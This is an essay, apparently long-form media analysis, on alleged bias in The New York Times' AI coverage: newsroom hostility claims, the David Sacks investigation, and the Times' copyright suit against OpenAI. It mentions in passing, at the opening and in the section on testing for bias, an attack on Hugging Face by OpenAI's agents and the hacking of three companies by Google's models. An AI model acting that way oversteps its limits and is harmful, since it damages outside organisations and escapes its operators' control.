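An anxiety index can track a change of mood without showing whether the mood is justified. For example, an accurate headline about the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents would have had to portray AI as acting on its own. Showing that the Times spreads undue alarm would require comparing its articles with what was known at the time, which none of these studies was designed to do.

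### An order against good news?

The charge of hostility rests partly on a rumour about the newsroom. In late 2022, in a Twitter thread about verification badges, the journalist Matt Yglesias wrote that the Times had decided a few years earlier to cover technology with "a very tough investigative lens". He called this "a very deliberate top-down decision" and said the resulting coverage was occasionally unfair and almost never curious about technology. He gave no source and named no editor. He has deleted the thread, but Upcarta has a copy. He also advised Sacks, Marc Andreessen and their circle to "take a deep breath" and enjoy being rich, so he wasn't simply taking the investors' side.

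Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, backed him up. She tweeted that she had "literally heard it from NYT reporters at the time", and that the order ruled out positive coverage even when a story was true and newsworthy. She later gave a milder account on Patrick McKenzie's podcast, in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. She said she had talked to a couple of people who had recently left the Times, whose judgement she mostly respected, and who had understood their job as finding things to hold technology companies to account for. She thought this was true "in some departments, in some contexts", but said other people at the Times had told her they felt no such pressure and would be outraged by it. McKenzie, who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe, went further and called it an official policy.

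The two versions are quite different. A ban on true stories because they are positive would be a scandal, but an instruction to look for wrongdoing is fairly ordinary on a beat that covers powerful companies, though Piper thought this one went too far. McKenzie's comparison with the White House beat is useful because reporters there look for malfeasance and also cover the government's important work.

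Piper is a credible source in that she has no obvious reason to protect the industry. She came to journalism through effective altruism and has done tough reporting on AI companies, including the story that OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' equity unless they promised never to criticise it. But her evidence is second-hand and her sources are anonymous, while Yglesias gave no evidence. No memo has surfaced, and the Times does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly. I think the allegation is a plausible report of how some reporters understood their instructions before ChatGPT existed.

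Piper also thinks the hostility has done practical harm. Before publishing her OpenAI story, she emailed the company the details, and it didn't reply. She believes that five years earlier someone would have talked to her off the record, and OpenAI might have fixed the policy before it made the news. The Times' technology desk also gets no reply from some companies. In an interview excerpted in *When NY Times tech reporters reach out for company comment* (Roush, 2026), Pui-Wing Tam, one of the desk's editors, said it contacts even people it expects not to respond, to check facts and give them "a fair chance to comment".

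Ashlee Vance, formerly of Bloomberg News, has made a similar complaint about technology journalism in general. *Vance on what's wrong with tech coverage* (Roush, 2025) quotes him as saying that most of the technology stories he reads are hostile from the outset.

### "Marketing for AI companies"

Roose's writing for the Times is hard to reconcile with a ban on good news. In one essay he described building apps by typing a sentence or two to an AI model, including LunchBox Buddy, which suggests lunches from a photograph of your fridge. He called this way of making software "a mind-blowing experience".

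Gary Marcus thought the essay read like marketing for AI companies. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, he pointed out that code for turning fridge photographs into recipes was already online and that the model had presumably trained on it, so the app couldn't show whether the model could build anything new. He also argued that the last 20% of a program is much harder than the first 80%, and that Roose, who by his own account had never written a line of code, had no idea how hard debugging is. He blamed the Times for not making Roose run his ideas past experts. He also thought Roose and Casey Newton accepted everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei told them when they interviewed him on their podcast.

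Marcus was right about LunchBox Buddy, and Roose should have told readers that such apps existed. But AI models have since improved so much at programming that Roose's broader enthusiasm has held up better than Marcus's doubts. Marcus worried that hype would put children off learning to code, and he recalled Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, who are still in demand. That example is a fair warning about forecasts of which jobs will disappear, but it is less useful for predicting what AI can do.

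Critics have thus accused Roose both of scaring the public about AI and of advertising it. His column belonged to the newsroom, so it is better evidence against a ban than anything in the Opinion section, such as Paul Ford's enthusiastic piece on AI coding. Still, columnists may have had a freedom that reporters on the technology desk did not. Reporters have at least written about AI out of curiosity. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described talking to Metz for an article on a social network that only AI bots may join.

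### The investigation of David Sacks

Accelerationists' angriest recent complaint is about a Times investigation of David Sacks, published on 30 November 2025 under the headline "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Five reporters had spent five months on it. Sacks was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, an unpaid role that let him keep some private investments. By July 2026 he had left the role but still co-chaired the president's science council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

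The reporters found that Sacks held 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, many of which could gain from policies he supported. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'* says they also found that his public ethics filings did not disclose the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency stakes, or when he sold the assets he had promised to sell. They described his push for looser limits on chip exports and his support for the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). His firm, Craft Ventures, owned 7.8% of BitGo, which provides services to stablecoin issuers. BitGo denied that the law had benefited it.

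Sacks hired Clare Locke, a law firm known for defamation work, which sent the Times a letter. Some outlets reported instead that he sued. TBPN Digest's *David Sacks fires back at NYT hoax factory hit piece* (2025) described him as "suing" the paper, and AMBCrypto's *'Nothing burger'* reported that he was suing for defamation. Two weeks after publication, an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), mentioned threatening letters but no lawsuit, and there has been no sign of one since.

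Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* mocked Sacks's lawyers for demanding that the paper "abandon" the article instead of requesting a retraction. But the lawyers were writing about claims the Times "intends to publish", so there was nothing to retract yet.

The lawyers did dispute some facts. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025), they denied that Sacks had for a time lacked an ethics letter on AI, and called some claims about his influence on government purchasing "completely made up". They also denied that he had dined with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and the Times removed that claim. Sacks cites the "fabricated dinner" as proof of bad faith. It looks more like ordinary checking, in which reporters ask the person concerned about a claim and drop it if they can't confirm it. The Times'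 spokesperson likewise said that its reporters "do not have an agenda" and publish what they confirm, and that the paper remained confident in the article.

Neither Sacks nor his defenders seem to have challenged the figures of 708 and 449, and NPR's reporter also found more than 400 investments tied to AI in public documents. Sacks and his defenders might have questioned what counts as "tied to AI", since few software start-ups would have denied any connection to AI by 2025. Gizmodo noted that 438 holdings were labelled as software or hardware companies despite their enthusiasm for AI.

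Sacks's best argument is about framing. He wrote that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline", and he has a point. According to the headline, he was already benefiting, but in the article the reporters wrote that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" and acknowledged that his filings made it hard to tell whether he had profited. Sacks says the job has cost him a lot of money because he had to sell promising investments. A conflict of interest can be serious even if the official never profits from it, and the article's evidence supports a headline about a conflict much better than one about a benefit.

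Much of the remaining dispute is about what an ethics waiver does. Sacks says the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that they were "sham ethics waivers" that in effect promised not to prosecute him for acts that would ordinarily break the law. If she is right, Sacks doesn't rebut the Times by pointing to the waivers, because a waiver lets an official act despite a conflict without removing it.

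Sacks's friends mostly skipped such details. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce and owns Time magazine, called the article "almost strategic sabotage" and wrote that America wins "by elevating builders, not tearing them down", according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*. Altman said "I am grateful we have him", according to AFP's *David Sacks* (2025). These testimonials don't rebut anything in the article. Altman's company, OpenAI, also had a stake in Sacks's work. Along with Google and Andreessen's venture capital firm, it had lobbied for an executive order against state AI laws. Sacks championed the order, and Trump signed it less than two weeks after the article appeared.

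Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2025), made a better defence in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* She accepted that Sacks and his friends would naturally profit if he did his job well, but argued that this was a minor drawback of having an adviser who understands AI. She recalled the 84-year-old senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money. Her argument disputes only how much the Times' findings matter. But she also wanted "radical transparency" from anyone so close to the president, and Sacks's filings, as the Times described them, fell well short of that.

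## Does suing OpenAI bias the Times' reporting?

The Times faulted David Sacks for shaping policy on an industry in which he held investments. The Times has a similar conflict of interest, because its parent company is suing three of the AI companies its reporters cover. Its stake in the outcome could affect how it reports on those companies, though it may not.

The Times has an undisputed stake in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but to prove bias, a critic also has to show that this stake influences the newsroom and changes its coverage. There is some reason to think it could influence the newsroom, but very little evidence that it has changed what the Times prints.

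### The lawsuits and the licensing deals

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of using millions of its articles to build chatbots that now compete with it. It claimed "billions of dollars" in damages without naming an exact sum, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn't the whole story* (2024). The Times also wanted OpenAI to destroy its training data. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) noted that OpenAI would then have to build a new dataset from works it had permission to use.

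The damages could reach billions of dollars. The news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). American copyright law normally sets a minimum award of $750 per infringed work, which would come to about $8 billion for all the publishers together. The total could be far lower, since a court may count a whole collection of articles as one work.

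The litigation costs the Times little compared with its profits. The Times had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court by July 2026, according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). That total includes spending on a suit it filed in 2025 against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. In the third quarter of 2026, the Times spent $3.8 million on such cases and made an operating profit of $121.9 million, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026).

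OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier has transformed the work into something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Judge Sidney Stein has narrowed the case without ruling on fair use. In April 2025 he dismissed the Times' unfair competition claim but let its main copyright claims go ahead, and he dismissed further claims in August 2026.

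In July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to penalise it. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request. In September all three parties to the Times' suit asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Justice Department filed a brief on OpenAI's side, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by the start of November, and any trial would probably be in 2027.

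The Times also earns money from AI by licensing its articles to AI companies. It signed a deal with Amazon in May 2025, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. One year of those payments would cover most of what the Times had spent on litigation by July 2026. The Times would therefore benefit most financially if AI companies prospered and had to pay for news, and it has no financial interest in seeing AI fail.

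### OpenAI's complaint about the coverage

Most of OpenAI's public complaints are about the lawsuit itself. At a live taping of Hard Fork in June 2025, for example, Sam Altman asked the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, whether they would talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He was referring to a request by the Times' lawyers that OpenAI keep ChatGPT logs indefinitely as possible evidence. Newton wrote in Platformer that the hosts declined to give their personal opinions of the case, and that Altman sent them a note that night saying he had taken "the joke" a bit too far. Nothing in Newton's account suggests that Altman accused them of slanted reporting.

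OpenAI says on its web page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that the Times "turned its news coverage into a platform for its legal arguments". This is probably the clearest statement of the charge of bias, though it comes from the company the Times is suing.

OpenAI's evidence includes the disclosures that the Times prints in articles about the company. OpenAI accepts that disclosures are common but objects that the Times often puts them in the middle of a story. This objection is weak because a disclosure is useful only if readers see it, and the ones OpenAI quotes are a sentence or two in brackets. The disclosures have also become fairer. The example from August 2024 contains only the Times' accusation, while those from late 2025 add that OpenAI denies it.

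In December 2025, the Times placed a disclosure of its copyright claim directly after OpenAI's assurances about how it protects users' private information. The passage OpenAI quotes doesn't mention that the Times was then also demanding access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which matters much more to a reader worried about privacy. OpenAI doesn't point out this omission.

OpenAI also points to two court rulings from June 2025, in which federal judges sided with Anthropic and Meta on whether training AI on books was fair use. OpenAI says the Times barely covered the rulings, while The Wall Street Journal, NPR, The Guardian and others reported them fully. If so, this is much better evidence of bias than the disclosures, because a conflict of interest could easily lead a newspaper to play down a ruling that helps the other side. But OpenAI doesn't say how many articles the Times or the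 Journal published, so readers can't judge how large the difference was.

It also makes the rulings sound more favourable than they were. As Newton explained in Platformer that week, the judge in the Anthropic case held that keeping pirated copies of books was not fair use, and the judge in the Meta case sympathised with the authors but thought they had made the wrong legal arguments. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The Journal isn't a neutral comparison either, because its owner, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

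### From the company to the newsroom

The best reason to suspect that the lawsuit affects reporters is that A. G. Sulzberger is both publisher of the newspaper and chairman of its parent company. In June 2026 he told a congress of news executives in Marseille that AI companies had built their products on "a brazen theft of intellectual property". The full text of his speech is in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*.

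He also criticised Google and Meta, which the Times is not suing, and said that even Anthropic had been unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses. He urged publishers to lobby legislators and to show the public how the technology companies were endangering journalism. But he said that AI could do a great deal of good and that neither the technology nor the companies were inherently evil.

Newspapers traditionally keep their business staff out of news decisions. This protects reporters from an advertising manager, but it can't fully protect them from the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, because the paper's top editor answers to him. Reporters who cover OpenAI know what he thinks of the company without being told. They may not write to please him, though, and many journalists would take some pride in not doing so.

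The Times did not report Sulzberger's speech in its news pages. Hertsgaard (2026), in *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*, noted that the company's business side issued the text as a press release instead, and attributed the lack of coverage to an old newsroom habit of almost never reporting on itself. This is some evidence against the charge of bias, because if Sulzberger were using the news pages for his campaign, he would presumably have started with his own speech. But he also benefited from the lack of coverage, since a news report could have included responses from the companies he accused.

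The Times' newsroom covers the lawsuit, and OpenAI says it first learned of the case by reading about it in the Times. One example is *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a Times article on the July 2026 request for penalties. The article attributes the accusations to the publishers' filing and lawyers, includes OpenAI's earlier denials of wrongdoing, and quotes a law professor on how unusual the request was.

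Still, the article gave the publishers' side more room. It quoted two of their lawyers, one of whom said OpenAI had lied to the court, but nobody from OpenAI, which had not immediately responded. An Associated Press report the following week included a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson and the company's argument that it limited access to chat logs to protect its users' privacy. The Times' earlier deadline probably explains the missing reply, but not the missing privacy argument, which OpenAI had been making for more than a year. The Associated Press also has a stake, since it has had a licensing deal with OpenAI since 2023, as its reporters acknowledged.

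Roose and Newton regularly mentioned the lawsuit on Hard Fork when they discussed OpenAI. They told Altman that they knew nothing about the Times' legal strategy and had no influence over it. That was a good answer to Altman, but it doesn't quite answer the charge that the lawsuit has biased the Times' journalists.

OpenAI's lawyers have tried to use the Times' own reporting against it. In November 2020 Cade Metz reported in the Times that OpenAI had trained its GPT-3 model on "nearly a trillion words" from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. A copyright holder has three years to sue after it discovers the copying, or should have discovered it. OpenAI argued that the Times should have known by late 2020 and had therefore sued too late over the earliest copying.

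Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He found that an article about training AI on the internet in general did not put the Times on notice that OpenAI had copied Times articles. He was only deciding whether to dismiss the claims early, and he allowed that later evidence might support OpenAI. He also didn't need to decide whether a company knows everything its reporters know, so the ruling isn't evidence that the Times keeps its newsroom and its lawyers apart.

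### Which slant would help the Times in court

To win on market harm, the Times has to persuade the court that chatbots can replace its journalism. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own staff. According to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not substitute for the Times' work.

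An article presenting AI as a powerful replacement for reporters would help the Times' case, while one presenting chatbots as useless for news would help OpenAI's. This counts against the claim that the lawsuit makes the Times dismissive of AI's abilities.

Stories about AI's failings do help some of the Times' arguments, however. In its complaint, the Times objected that chatbots attribute to it things it never published. Sulzberger made both points in Marseille, warning that chatbots were replacing newspapers and that they misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers. Both can be true, because people will often accept an unreliable substitute if it is free. But a reporter trying to help the lawsuit would have no simple rule for whether to praise or criticize AI.

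The danger of AI matters even less to the case, because whether OpenAI was entitled to copy articles doesn't depend on whether a future system could escape human control. The lawsuit gives the Times no obvious reason to compare rationalists to a religious sect, and little reason to print their warnings.

Bias from the lawsuit would better fit one of the accelerationists' complaints. The Justice Department argued in its brief that training AI has a public benefit that outweighs the harm to publishers, and OpenAI emphasizes medical research on its page about the case. Articles about AI speeding up medicine would support that argument, so a biased newspaper might publish too few of them. It might also be too sympathetic to publishers and give too much space to OpenAI's misconduct, which could pressure the company to settle. The benefit to the Times would probably be small, because Stein has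 to decide based on the evidence the parties file, not the paper's coverage.

The lawsuit also came too late to explain much of the coverage that critics resent. Metz's article on Slate Star Codex appeared almost three years earlier, and Roose's account of the Bing chatbot ten months earlier. If editors ordered tough coverage of technology companies, as Matt Yglesias claimed in 2022, they did so before ChatGPT existed. After the suit, Roose wrote so warmly about building apps with AI that Gary Marcus compared the article to marketing.

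### How to test for bias

Researchers could test for bias by comparing how the Times' coverage changed after it sued OpenAI in December 2023 with how coverage changed at newspapers that had neither sued an AI company nor signed a deal with one. They would need the other newspapers because AI changed so much over the same period that coverage might have shifted without a lawsuit. The test could still miss some bias, since chatbots had threatened the Times' business since ChatGPT appeared a year before the suit. Researchers could repeat the test using the date the Times sued Perplexity.

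Comparing the Times' coverage of different companies might be a better test for bias. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Anthropic, and it has reported on similar incidents at several of these companies. In September 2026, it covered both the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the hacking of three companies by Google's models. Researchers could compare how prominently it placed such stories, how it worded the headlines, and how far down it put each company's response. Microsoft and Amazon would make an especially good pair because both sell cloud computing and AI, but the Times is suing Microsoft and receives money from Amazon.

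Researchers could also compare the Times with newspapers that have licensing deals with OpenAI, but those papers have the opposite stake. OpenAI's page lists more than half a dozen partners, including Axios, The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst, News Corp and Vox Media. The media commentator Jeff Jarvis regards such deals as lobbying by the AI companies. If he is right, and the Times turned out to be harsher on OpenAI than News Corp's Wall Street Journal, either paper could be the biased one. Researchers would again need newspapers with no deal and no lawsuit as a baseline.

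The June 2025 fair use rulings would be a good first test for bias, because every newspaper had the same news to report and OpenAI has already made a specific accusation. Counting the articles and the space each paper gave to both sides would take a few days. Roose left the Times, which is suing OpenAI, for The Atlantic, which has a deal with it, so comparing his writing before and after the move would be a smaller test. But any change might just reflect a change in his opinions.

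Any such study would have to account for ordinary mistakes, which look suspicious when the publisher has a stake. Axios disclosed its agreement with OpenAI in its report on the September motions, then corrected the article "to more accurately reflect the Times' viewpoint" on the rulings OpenAI cited. The mistake was probably innocent. If the Times had made the same mistake about OpenAI's viewpoint, OpenAI would probably have listed it on its page.
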